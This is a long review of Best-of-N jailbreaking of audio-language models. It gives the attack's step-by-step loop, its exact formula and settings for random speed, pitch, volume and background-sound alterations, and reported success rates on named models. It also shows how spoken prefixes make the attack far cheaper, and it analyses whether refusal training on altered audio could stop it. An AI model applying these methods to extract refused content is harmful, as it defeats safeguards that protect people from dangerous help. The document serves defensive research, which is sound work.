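# Training audio-language models to refuse randomly altered spoken requests

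## Spoken requests, refusal training and the question at issue

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Many voice assistants use one to process speech directly, without a separate program transcribing it first. Developers train these models to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon, and the models usually refuse when someone simply speaks such a request.

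A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a very simple way to find one. The attacker takes one recording of a harmful request, makes randomly altered copies of it (faster, higher, louder, with noise or music behind the voice) and sends up to N of them until one gets a harmful answer. As the attacker sends more copies, more requests get harmful answers, and the growth follows a regular curve. An obvious countermeasure is to include altered recordings in the refusal training, but it is an open question whether that would stop the growth, slow it, or only force the attacker to send more copies.

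### From a recording to an answer

Most audio-language models have three parts. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists them as an acoustic encoder, a projector (which others call an adapter) and a language model. *Voxtral* (2025), the technical report on two open models from the French company Mistral AI, gives enough detail to follow a recording through the whole model.

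The recording starts as a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings. Voxtral's encoder comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which takes 16,000 readings per second. Software first turns the list into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The original Whisper uses 80 bands, measured over 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, and the values are logarithms, hence the name "log-Mel spectrogram". Voxtral uses a later Whisper encoder with 128 bands.

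The encoder halves the number of time steps, then passes the result through layers that relate each moment to every other moment in the same 30 seconds. It outputs 50 vectors (lists of numbers) per second of audio. The adapter merges every four vectors into one, and the language model processes the merged vectors much as it processes the vectors that represent written words. Voxtral pads every recording to a multiple of 30 seconds, so even a short question starts as 480,000 readings, which become 3,000 spectrogram columns, then 1,500 vectors, and finally the 375 vectors that the language model receives.

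This path includes no written transcript, although a few models add one, so the attack can affect the language model through the sound of a request as well as its words. Speeding a recording up by a tenth, for example, shortens the pattern in the spectrogram and shifts it towards higher bands. This changes the vectors that reach the language model, even though a human listener would still write down the same words. The three-part design may not fit every commercial system. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single network, trained end to end, that processes all inputs and outputs.

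The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature. At $T = 1$ the draw follows the model's own probabilities. As $T$ approaches 0, the top-scoring token wins every time. So at temperature 1 the same recording, sent twice, can get a refusal once and an answer once. Hughes and colleagues checked how often this happens. They took altered recordings that had already drawn a harmful answer, sent each one another 100 times at temperature 1, and got a harmful answer only 15% of the time on average. Even at temperature 0 the commercial services did not always repeat themselves, because of rounding and the way they spread a computation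 over many machines.

A refusal usually shows in its first word, so Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, compare the combined score of refusing openers such as "I'm" and "Sorry" with that of complying openers such as "Sure" and "Here". The difference, or margin, is the logarithm of the odds of a refusing opening over a complying one at temperature 1, so an alteration that lowers it by 2.3 multiplies the odds of a complying opening by about ten. On clean harmful speech, they measured an average margin of 6.85 for Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba. That converts to odds of roughly 940 to 1, though they did not observe those odds directly. An answer that opens with "Sure" can also still end as a refusal.

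### Refusal training and where it can fall short

Refusal training is ordinary fine-tuning on a particular set of examples. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals, mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, and adjust the model's weights so that the wanted answers become more probable. Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, write the standard objective as

$$\min_{w}\; \alpha f(w; D_{\text{safety}}) + (1-\alpha) f(w; D_{\text{benign}})$$

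Here $w$ is the model's weights, each $D$ is a set of examples, and $\alpha$ sets how much the safety examples count. The loss $f$ is cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the target answer. The second term is there because the first does not penalise a model that refuses every request.

Two features of this objective matter for Best-of-N jailbreaking. It covers only the recordings in the training set, and it gives little reward for making an already likely refusal even more likely. If we treat a refusal as a single event, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by about 0.59, whereas raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999 lowers the loss by only 0.0009. The second improvement still matters a great deal when an attacker can make thousands of attempts.

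Much of an audio-language model's refusal behaviour comes from its text model, which went through safety training before an encoder was attached. Foo and Lee tested this on five models. They found the direction in a model's internal activations along which harmful and harmless requests differ on average, deleted it at one place, and measured the change in the margin. In Qwen2.5-Omni, deleting it at layer 16 of the 28-layer language model cut the margin by 7.10, compared with 0.013 for deleting its counterpart at the adapter. Deleting a direction computed only from written requests had 99% as much effect on spoken ones. The size of the effect depends on the comparison set, and it shrank to 1.79 with more natural harmless prompts. Foo and Lee do not claim to have found where the model computes a refusal, but the dependence on the inherited text model seems well supported.

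Refusals learned from text mostly carry over to plain speech. OpenAI scored GPT-4o's answers as safe on 95% of written test requests and 93% of spoken ones. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found refusal rates above 91% for GPT-4o-Audio and every open model it tested, with little loss from text to speech, and Gemini-3-Pro refused more often when the request was spoken. Some models refuse less reliably. In Foo and Lee's tests, refusal of clean synthetic speech ranged from 100% for Qwen2.5-Omni down to 60% for the smaller Voxtral, and they dropped a sixth model because it refused almost nothing.

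Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token, so their rates reflect only a model's most probable response to each recording. They miss a complying answer that would appear once in a thousand draws. The same models did much worse under deliberate pressure. When a conversation led up to the harmful request over several turns, most of them refused fewer than 15% of written requests.

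There are also reasons to think the sound itself matters. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft made the spoken refusal examples for Phi-4-Multimodal by running written ones through text-to-speech software, so they contain only a voice. Mistral's team found that relying on synthetic voices alone generalised poorly to real people, especially those with accents, and that the model would often transcribe a question instead of answering it. Although the model was failing to follow instructions rather than failing to refuse, this shows that learned behaviour can fail when the voice changes, even if the task stays the same. OpenAI similarly warned that tests using synthetic speech may miss intonation, background noise and cross-talk.

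The most direct demonstration comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2-Audio, another open model, on 1,000 harmful requests with reasoned refusals and 2,000 harmless examples. Harmful answers to plain spoken requests fell from 12.31% to zero. The trained model still gave harmful answers to 50.56% of reworded requests and to 26.25% of recordings with three seconds of specially computed noise at the end. They conjecture that an altered recording shifts the model's internal activations away from those on which it learned to refuse. Neither test used random augmentations, since rewording changes the words and computing the noise requires full access to the model's weights. The results therefore show only that a model can give no harmful answers to plain recordings and still often give them when the requests are reworded or the recordings are altered.

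### Augmentation in speech recognition

A standard way to help speech recognisers cope with noisy rooms and fast talkers is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training recordings and leaves the transcripts unchanged. In *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition*, Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2015) tripled their data by adding copies at 90% and 110% of the original speed. The share of words their system got wrong fell from 20.7% to 19.3% on a well-known set of telephone conversations. It fell only from 30.8% to 30.7% on another task, where the training data already included simulated echo, possibly because the echo had supplied enough variety.

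*SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) altered the spectrogram instead of the waveform, warping it and blanking out blocks of time and frequency. OpenAI first trained Whisper without augmentation, relying on the variety in 680,000 hours of internet audio, and added SpecAugment only for a later version.

Augmentation-based safety training applies this method with a refusal as the answer that stays fixed while the sound varies. This is reasonable, but success has to be judged differently. A speech recogniser gets one recording at a time and its makers care about the average, so a fall from 20.7% to 19.3% is a welcome improvement. Best-of-N jailbreaking picks out the worst result from thousands, so a better average is not enough.

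Robust recognition can even help an attacker. An encoder that copes well with noise and changes of speed will pass the content of an altered harmful request to the language model intact, but that does not determine whether the model refuses.

### Two rates and two sets of requests

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. For Best-of-N jailbreaking it depends on the number of attempts. With $n$ requests, and $s_i(N)$ equal to 1 if any of the first $N$ altered versions of request $i$ gets a harmful answer and 0 otherwise,

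$$\text{attack success rate}(N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(N)$$

Studies differ in how they decide which answers count as harmful. Hughes and colleagues used a language model as a first judge, reviewed every flagged answer by hand, and counted partial information as a success. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, used only a language model to judge answers. The two studies' percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

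The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. It should be reported with every attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. In Feng and colleagues' figures for ten open models, adding a defensive instruction to the prompt cut the attack success rate, averaged over five attacks and the plain spoken requests, from 24.5% to 6.4%, but raised the benign refusal rate from 17.1% to 46.1%.

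HarmBench is a collection of harmful test requests. Hughes and colleagues had people read 159 of them aloud. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so it can be used to measure both rates.

### The question, and the evidence so far

Suppose a model refuses randomly altered versions of a certain request 999 times in 1,000. After training on altered recordings it refuses 9,999 times in 10,000. By the usual way of reporting such things, training has removed nine tenths of the failures. Now suppose the attacker can try 10,000 times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$, which gives these figures for the invented model:

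| Attempts | Before training (p = 0.001) | After training (p = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.999% | 99.995% |

Training lowers the attacker's chance of success at 10,000 attempts from near-certainty to 63%, which is a real gain. But the right-hand column is the left-hand one moved down a row, so an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts has the same chance of success as before training. If training had brought $p$ to exactly zero, no number of attempts would help. Real test sets contain many requests with different values of $p$, and training may lower $p$ more for some requests than for others, so the overall success curve could either shift or flatten.

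A conventional test would be unlikely to reveal any of this. Suppose all 159 HarmBench requests were as likely to get a harmful answer as the invented one, and a tester sent each once. The tester would have an 85% chance of seeing no harmful answers before training and a 98% chance after it.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained an audio-language model to refuse randomly altered recordings and then measured its attack success rate across a wide range of attempt counts. Hughes and colleagues suggested in 2024 that successful attacks could supply data for adversarial training, but left this for future work. Feng and colleagues' review lists three defences that retrain the model: one trains on perturbations computed to defeat the model, one trains on synthetic internal representations, and one reshapes the model's representations directly. The review describes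 none of them as training on random changes of speed, pitch or background sound, and its own experiments cover only an input filter and a defensive prompt. *AEGIS* (2026), among the newest defences, reports the percentages of unsafe outputs and over-refusals on its benchmarks. Such percentages can show that a defence helps against a given number of attempts, but not how much it still helps when the attacker makes ten times as many.

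## How Best-of-N jailbreaking works on audio

Hughes and colleagues discovered Best-of-N jailbreaking while testing audio-language models for weaknesses, after simpler methods had mostly failed. They first changed one property of a recording at a time. Starting from a synthetic American voice, they varied the speed, pitch, volume, room echo and background sounds, and also tried other accents and tones of voice. No single change raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests by more than about five percentage points on any model. They suspected that the models' ordinary training already covered such standard changes, which is a mildly encouraging sign that training could remove the weakness. But some single changes did help a little, so they applied several at once, at random strengths, and repeated this many times.

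### One attempt, step by step

The attacker needs one recording of the request and the same access to the model that any customer has. The method uses neither the model's weights nor the probabilities it assigns to words. One attempt goes like this:

1. Draw six random numbers, one each for speed, pitch, background speech, background noise, volume and background music. Each comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.25.
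2. Convert each number into the strength of its effect, using a fixed formula.
3. Apply the six effects to the whole recording, in the order just given.
4. Send the result to the model and collect the answer.
5. Have a second language model grade the answer. Stop if it is harmful. Otherwise go back to step 1, unless N attempts have already failed.

The attack doesn't use the results of earlier attempts. This makes it crude, since it never builds on a near miss, but it also means attempts can run in parallel.

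The formula in step 2, with $x$ for the random number, is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2^{1.5x} & \text{for speed} \\ 2000x & \text{for pitch} \\ 10^{3x} & \text{for volume} \\ 20x + 10 & \text{for background speech, noise and music} \end{cases}$$

The speed and volume values are multipliers, and the pitch value is in cents, or hundredths of a semitone. The three background values are signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, which measure how strong the voice is compared with the added sound. For example, if the six draws are 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.25 and −0.2, the software plays the recording 1.23 times as fast, lowers it by two semitones, adds a second voice at a ratio of 16 decibels and noise at 10, multiplies the volume by 5.6, and finally adds music at 6 decibels.

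The order affects the sound because each effect acts on the output of the one before. Speed and pitch come first, so they alter the voice making the request but not the background sounds. Volume comes fifth, so it raises or lowers the voice, the background speech and the noise together. Hughes and colleagues tested only this order.

Best-of-N Jailbreaking also used the same three background clips in every attempt, varying only their loudness. The clips, one each of speech, noise and music, came from a public collection called MUSAN. Using the same clips made the results easier to analyse, but the researchers noted that drawing from the whole collection might strengthen the attack. A model trained on recordings with those three clips might learn to refuse whenever that piece of music is playing, and an attacker could get around the training by choosing another piece.

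In step 5, GPT-4o graded the answers using HarmBench's grading instructions. Over thousands of attempts, any grader has many chances to make a mistake, and one false positive ends the loop, so Hughes and colleagues added mechanical rules. An answer did not count if it was 50 words or shorter, differed from the request by eight words or fewer, or contained phrases typical of a model trying to decode a garbled message. When human reviewers later overruled the grader, the request counted as a failure even though the loop had stopped early, so the published rates may be slightly too low.

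### The distribution a defender has to match

Training a model against this attack requires knowing which recordings it produces, and the published ranges alone are misleading. The last two columns below follow from the formula and σ = 0.25.

| Effect, in order | Published range | Middle 68% of draws | Middle 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | one third to 3 times | 0.77 to 1.30 times | 0.60 to 1.66 times |
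| Pitch | 20 semitones either way | 5 semitones either way | 9.8 semitones either way |
| Background speech | −10 to 30 dB | 5 to 15 dB | 0.2 to 19.8 dB |
| Background noise | −10 to 30 dB | 5 to 15 dB | 0.2 to 19.8 dB |
| Volume | 0.001 to 1,000 times | 0.18 to 5.6 times | 0.03 to 30 times |
| Background music | −10 to 30 dB | 5 to 15 dB | 0.2 to 19.8 dB |

The ends of the published ranges correspond to $x = \pm 1$, which is four standard deviations from the mean. (For speed, the formula gives 0.35 and 2.83, so "one third to 3 times" is rounded.) In about 76% of the attack's recordings, all six values of $x$ lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If a defender instead drew each $x$ uniformly from the whole range, fewer than 2% of the training recordings would meet that condition, and most would be much harsher than what the attacker usually sends.

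The formula sets no limit on how extreme a value can be, so unless the software adds one, 7,200 attempts at a request should include about three recordings with at least one value outside the published range.

Hughes and colleagues describe the decibel scale for background sounds in two opposite ways. In the appendix that lists the augmentations, the added sound is inaudible at −10 decibels and dominant at 30. In the appendix on single changes, the background almost covers the request at −25, and the recording sounds like the original at 25.

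The second description is the right one. A signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the wanted sound divided by the power of the unwanted one, so a higher ratio means a quieter background. The program that Hughes and colleagues name for the mixing follows the same convention. Kaldi's *wav-reverberate.cc* (2015), part of an open-source toolkit for speech recognition, scales the added sound so that

$$P_{\text{background}} = P_{\text{voice}} \times 10^{-\text{SNR}/10}$$

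where $P$ is average power and SNR is the ratio in decibels. At 30 decibels the background has a thousandth of the voice's power, at 0 the two are equal, and at −10 the background has ten times as much. (The second description has a slip of its own. It puts equal loudness at a ratio of 1, which is correct for the plain ratio but corresponds to 0 in decibels.)

An average draw gives 10 decibels, so each background sound typically has a tenth of the voice's power, and a given sound is louder than the voice in only about 2% of attempts. A defender who trusted the first description and flipped the sign to match it would train on recordings whose typical background had ten times the voice's power. The model might then learn to refuse recordings too noisy for anyone to make out a request.

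The three background sounds do add up, however. Kaldi measures the power of whatever recording it receives, so if each mix feeds the next, it sets the noise level relative to the voice and background speech combined, and the music level relative to the voice, background speech and noise combined. With every ratio at 10 decibels, the total background has about a third of the voice's power, equivalent to a single sound at a ratio of 4.8 decibels. The request is still clearly louder than the background. This fits the experiments with single changes, in which noise and music worked best at ratios above 0 and background speech rarely helped.

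### Results on four models from 2024

For the main experiment, Hughes and colleagues used the 159 HarmBench requests in human voices, a sampling temperature of 1, answers of at most 200 tokens, and N = 7,200. That allows for over a million queries per model, although the loop for each request stops early if a jailbreak succeeds. Three of the four models were commercial: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o through OpenAI's Realtime service. GPT-4o answered in both speech and text, and the grader used the text. The fourth model was DiVA, an open research model built on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

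The attack success rate was 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% for GPT-4o Realtime and 87% for DiVA. The rates rose with the number of attempts, approximately following a power law.

In their introduction, Hughes and colleagues give 72% for GPT-4o Realtime instead of 71%. Both figures are probably the same result, rounded in one place and truncated in the other, since 114 of 159 requests is 71.7%. However, according to a footnote, the GPT-4o audio results cover only 74 requests because of restrictions on the service. The footnote accompanies the experiments on single changes and may apply only to those. If it also applies to the main result, the 71% is based on less than half as many requests as the other figures.

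Spoken attacks succeeded more often than typed ones on the Gemini models, but less often on GPT-4o. When Hughes and colleagues randomly scrambled and capitalised letters in typed requests, the attack succeeded on 48% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 61% for Gemini 1.5 Flash with 7,200 attempts. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 87% of typed requests and 71% of spoken ones, although the spoken requests went through a separate service.

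All of these models are now outdated, and newer generations have replaced the commercial ones, so the percentages should not be used as estimates for a voice assistant of late 2026. The method is less dated. Hughes and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, in a version that added OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the list of systems it defeats.

### How much the alterations contribute

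Because answers vary at temperature 1, an attacker could keep sending the original recording until the model complies. Hughes and colleagues tested this by sending each unaltered recording 500 times. Sending 500 altered versions instead succeeded on 3 times as many requests with GPT-4o and 4.75 times as many with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gap widened with more attempts.

Repeating one altered recording is much less effective than altering the request anew for each attempt. In shorter runs of 480 attempts per request, Hughes and colleagues set σ to 0, so that every attempt used the same augmentation. By their formula, this keeps the original speed, pitch and volume and adds all three background sounds at 10 decibels. The attack success rate still rose with the number of attempts, but far more slowly than with a new random augmentation each time. The advantage therefore seems to come more from varying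 the recording than from adding noise or music. This makes the attack harder to defend against, because there is no single sound to train against.

The amount of variety also mattered, with a σ of 0.25 doing better than 0.1 or 0.5. At 0.1, about two thirds of draws keep the speed within roughly a tenth of the original and the pitch within two semitones, so the attempts resemble one another. At 0.5, the same share covers speeds from 0.59 to 1.68 times the original and pitch shifts of up to ten semitones in either direction, so more of the recordings are probably unintelligible. When speed was the only change, success fell almost to zero above three times the original speed.

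Using all six effects also worked better than using four, and a sampling temperature of 1 worked better than 1.2 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. These were coarse comparisons, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge doing little to optimise the choice of augmentations. The spread of 0.25 was the best of three they tried against a 2024 model. An attacker facing a model trained only on that spread could try another, so a defender would be wise to train on several.

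Randomness in the model's answers also contributes to the attack's success. Hughes and colleagues repeated the attack at temperature 0 with up to 1,200 attempts on audio. It remained effective, but its effectiveness fell more than it had with typed requests or images. They suggest that the services filter incoming sound heavily, which would weaken the effect of the alterations and make the attack depend more on randomness in the answers. GPT-4o, for instance, appeared to detect when someone was speaking and to have trouble with sounds other than speech. If so, some of the added noise and music may never have reached the language model.

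### Adding a spoken prefix

The attack needs far fewer attempts when combined with another one. Hughes and colleagues used an automated search to find opening passages that made refusals less likely across many requests. They converted a passage to speech, placed it before every recorded request, and applied the random augmentations to the combined recording.

On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 31 attempts with the prefix succeeded on as many requests as 6,000 attempts without it, which is 194 times fewer. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, 24 attempts were enough, or 250 times fewer. At 6,000 attempts, adding the prefix raised the attack success rate from 59% to 87% on Pro and from 70% to 94% on Flash. Best-of-N with the prefix was not tested on GPT-4o's audio service because of the cost.

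Much of this gain comes from the words. Without any random augmentation, the best prefix from the search got harmful answers to 34% of requests on Pro and 77% on Flash. Hughes and colleagues also tested drawing a different prefix for each attempt from a set of 164, without altering the sound. On Flash, this got harmful answers to half the requests within 3 attempts on average, and eventually to 98% of them.

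This limits what augmentation-based safety training could achieve even if it worked perfectly. Because the training would vary only the sound, a model might refuse every altered recording of a plainly worded request and still answer when the wording changes. Tests of such training should therefore report results with and without a prefix separately. Otherwise, failures caused by the prefix's wording could hide an improvement in refusing altered audio.

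### A later test on twelve models

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Best-of-N jailbreaking and seven other attacks on 12 audio-language models in *JALMBench*. They took 246 harmful requests from four existing collections, converted them to speech with Google's text-to-speech software, and made 600 altered versions of each using Hughes and colleagues' method. On average, the models gave harmful answers to about 22% of the requests in unaltered speech, and to 88.9% when the attack had 600 altered versions of each request to choose from.

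The two commercial models had very low attack success rates on unaltered recordings, but GPT-4o-Audio's rose from 3.3% to 65.4%, the lowest result of the twelve models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.7% to 97.6%. DiVA, the only model that both studies tested, reached 85.3%, close to the 87% that Hughes and colleagues found with twelve times as many attempts. But the studies used different requests, voices and grading, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

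Peng and colleagues used greedy decoding, so sending an open model the original recording again would gain an attacker almost nothing, and nearly all of the increase on the open models must come from the alterations. This is stronger evidence that the alterations matter than the temperature-0 runs of Hughes and colleagues, in which the commercial services kept some randomness.

The benchmark also included an attack that makes 18 versions of each recording, each with one preset change, such as a different pitch, speed or accent. Its success rate was only 5.7% on GPT-4o-Audio and 9.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. This agrees with the early finding that well-defended models withstand single changes, although some of the difference must come from having 18 attempts instead of 600.

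The absolute success rates are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o graded the answers, counting 4 or above on a five-point scale as harmful, and nobody reviewed every success by hand. Peng and colleagues had people check 180 answers, and the agreement was very good, with only three harmless answers marked as harmful. But that sample covered nine kinds of input and twelve models, with at most one success from each pairing, so it included at most twelve Best-of-N successes. With 600 attempts per request, a grader that wrongly flagged just one refusal in 10,000 would count about 6% of fully refused requests as successes. Such errors could not explain a rise from 3.3% to 65.4%, but they could make it hard to distinguish 90% from 97%.

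Peng and colleagues also recorded how many attempts the successful attacks needed. The average was 57.7 without a defence, between 88 and 106 with three defensive prompts, and 118 with a Microsoft filter that screens the model's answers. These averages exclude requests for which all 600 attempts failed, so a defence could block many requests completely without changing the average much. Even so, having to make twice as many attempts is a small obstacle for an attacker who can automate them.

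They also timed the attacks and judged that those with success rates above 60%, including Best-of-N, were impractical because they typically took at least 100 seconds per request. That may be true for someone talking to a voice assistant in real time, but the delay matters less to someone who can leave a script running for hours.

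## Why random alterations sometimes succeed

Whether training can stop Best-of-N jailbreaking depends on why altered recordings sometimes succeed. Two explanations are plausible, and they predict different results from training. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), a study of random changes to written requests, left the question to future work. Hughes and colleagues examined it for audio in a long appendix, mostly using Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro.

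### Coverage gaps and residual chance

One explanation is that refusal training missed some kinds of recording. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*. A model's general training data is much more varied than its refusal training data, so the model can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse. Their clearest example was Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64 and gave harmful answers to some of them. The audio equivalent would be a model that understands a fast, high voice over music but has learned to refuse harmful requests only in clear speech.

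If coverage gaps are the cause, training on altered recordings should help a lot, at least against the kinds of alteration it includes. If that training closed every gap, an attacker would gain nothing from further attempts.

The other explanation is chance. The software draws each token at random, so a model may have a small probability of complying with almost any version of a request, and an attacker who tries often enough will eventually succeed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reran 876 unaltered harmful prompts on four text models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and found that the models refused inconsistently. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) treats each request as having its own probability of success per attempt, which is tiny for some requests.

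If altered requests succeed because the model still has some chance of complying on any attempt, training on altered recordings should work no better than training on the same number of plain ones. Both would help only by making the model more likely to refuse in general, and an attacker could compensate by making more attempts.

Both explanations predict that trying more alterations will raise the success rate, so a rise does not show which is right. Feng and colleagues argue that ordinary audio processing can shift a recording away from what safety training covered. In their tests on ten open models, plain harmful speech succeeded 7.1% of the time, and the best of 20 processed versions succeeded 22.3% of the time. Because this compares one attempt with 20, it fits either explanation.

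### No alteration works on many requests

In tests of single changes, no alteration worked on many requests, which suggests that refusal training had not missed a whole category of recordings, such as fast speech. The largest gain was about five percentage points, and this is probably an overestimate because it is the best result from many settings. Changes of volume and pitch showed no clear trend, and echo made almost no difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DiVA were slightly more vulnerable at speeds between normal and double, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was more vulnerable to slowed recordings.

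Newer tests disagree on how much vocal delivery matters. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) found that attacks that changed only the tone of voice succeeded less than 10% of the time on every model. On GPT-4o, an authoritative tone did no better than plain synthetic speech, at 6% each. However, *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that the speaker's emotion greatly affected the safety of many models. For Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference in unsafe answer rates between the safest and least safe emotions was about as large as the average rate. Some models may therefore have broader weaknesses with emotional speech, but Best-of-N's six effects do not vary emotion.

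Combining effects does not produce an alteration that works on most requests either. Hughes and colleagues drew 480 random combinations and applied each one to all 159 requests. No combination worked on more than 4% of them (six requests) on either Gemini model.

That is about what luck alone would produce. For a later analysis, the researchers collected all 902 successes from such a grid. If the grid covered one model and one voice, it had 76,320 attempts, so about 1.2% succeeded, or an average of 1.9 requests per combination. If every attempt had the same 1.2% chance, the luckiest of the 480 combinations should work on about seven requests. There is no sign that any combination was better than the others across requests in general.

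Deliberate searches also failed. The researchers tried every combination of the two best settings for each effect, which reached success rates of 5% on Flash and 8% on Pro. They also built up combinations step by step, keeping each change that raised the success rate on 60 requests. The gains levelled off after 12 steps and did not carry over to new requests. An evolutionary search algorithm produced no upward trend.

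*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that attacks a model resists separately can succeed together, because combining them takes the input further from the training data. The audio results give this only limited support. In the full attack, six effects worked better than four, but any one combination was about as weak as a single change.

### The same recording rarely works twice

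When Hughes and colleagues sent successful recordings to Gemini 1.5 Flash again, the average success rate was 15%, but the median was only about 2%. (The audio appendix gives 200 repeats per recording, and the main text gives 100.) So the model almost always refuses half of the recordings that had succeeded, which fits well with the idea that they succeeded by residual chance.

The 15% average, however, is far above the 1.2% estimated for a fresh alteration, and this points towards gaps. The attack stops at its first success, so each request contributes one recording, and recordings with a high chance of success are more likely to be the one. Let $p$ be the chance that a particular altered recording of a request gets a harmful answer, and $\bar p$ its average over all random alterations of that request. The expected reliability of the first success is then

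$$\frac{\overline{p^2}}{\bar p} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

If every alteration of a request had the same chance of succeeding, that chance would have zero variance, and reusing the first successful alteration would work no more often than trying a new one. In these figures it worked about ten times as often, so some alterations must be much more effective than others on the same request.

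This also explains why resending one altered recording is a poor attack. Suppose one alteration in 20 gets a harmful answer 40% of the time and the rest never do, which makes the average chance 2%. An attacker who sends 100 fresh alterations has an 87% chance of at least one success, but an attacker who sends one alteration 100 times has only a 5% chance, because that alteration probably never works. If every alteration had a 2% chance, both attackers would succeed 87% of the time. Hughes and colleagues saw slow progress when they kept the alteration fixed, which is further evidence that alterations differ in how often they succeed.

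They also tested how far a recording's advantage extends to similar recordings:

| Change to a successful recording | Later success rate |
|---|---|
| None (same file) | 14.57% |
| Same alteration applied again, giving a file that sounds identical | 9.66% |
| "Please" and "thanks" added to the request before altering it | 2.45% |
| Request sped up by 10% before altering it | about a tenth of the original rate |

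The second file differs from the first because the program that changes the speed is slightly random. Over half of the waveform's values changed a little, and the difference was inaudible, but it cut the recording's success rate by a third. Speeding the request up by 10%, which is small compared with the changes the attack itself makes, lowered the rate to roughly 1.5%, close to that of a new random alteration.

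If success depended only on luck in sampling the answer, none of these changes should have mattered. The gaps seem real but very narrow.

### Successes are hard to predict from the sound

A defender would like to know where the gaps are. Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns in several ways and found little.

The researchers first took successful alterations, each described by its six random numbers, and used software to compress them to three dimensions and sort them into five groups. The successes tended to cluster, which the researchers attributed to models being more vulnerable to audio that is less like their training data. This is weak evidence for gaps in training coverage, because the sorting method always returns as many groups as the user requests and the analysis did not compare successes with failures. The groups had no visible connection with the topics of the requests.

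A better test used 1,804 altered recordings, with equal numbers of successes and failures for each request. The researchers passed these through Whisper's encoder and found no separation between successes and failures, either across all requests or within the individual requests they examined.

They then trained classifiers to predict success from the six numbers and a Whisper encoding of the unaltered recording. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC was 0.65 with both inputs, 0.68 without the encoding, and lowest without the six numbers.

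The encoding could help little, because each request appeared equally often among the successes and the failures. The score of 0.68 therefore reflects the predictive value of the six numbers alone, and it is only a little better than guessing. No classifier could have reached 1, since the same file sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If the chances of success for different alterations of a request followed an exponential distribution with a small average, even a classifier given the exact chances would score only 0.75. The real distribution may be more uneven, which would raise that limit.

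Work on text models suggests that the pattern exists but lies deeper in the model. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, added random noise to the vectors that represent a request's words. The largest experiments, on two Qwen models, used 100 altered versions of each of 400 requests and sampled 300 answers to each version, enough to separate an alteration's own chance of success from luck in sampling.

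Biroli then used each model's internal activations, taken before it had written a word, to predict which versions of a request would be more successful. The predictions explained 67% to 76% of the variation on new requests in three of the five models. They explained 40% in a model without safety training and 19% in Gemma 2, where the measurements were much noisier. Predictions from the input layer explained none of the variation, and the best predictions came from layers 80% to 95% of the way through the model.

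This may be why Whisper's encodings did not help. They represent the sound before the language model has processed it, and the difference between success and failure may appear only later. Nobody has published the same test on an audio-language model.

Biroli also showed that these differences affect the answer. A tiny adjustment to the noise, chosen using the model's weights, raised the rate of unsafe answers from 5.6% to 16.4%, and the opposite adjustment lowered it to 2.2%. Random adjustments, even larger ones, barely changed the rate. The automatic grader was far too strict on this model, since people judged only 14% of the answers it flagged to be harmful. But with a more accurate grader, the opposite adjustment still cut the rate from 0.73% to 0.14%.

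### Removing the randomness from answers

At temperature 0, a model always gives its most probable response, so little randomness should remain in its responses. An altered request can then succeed only if the model would normally comply with it, which is a real gap in its refusals.

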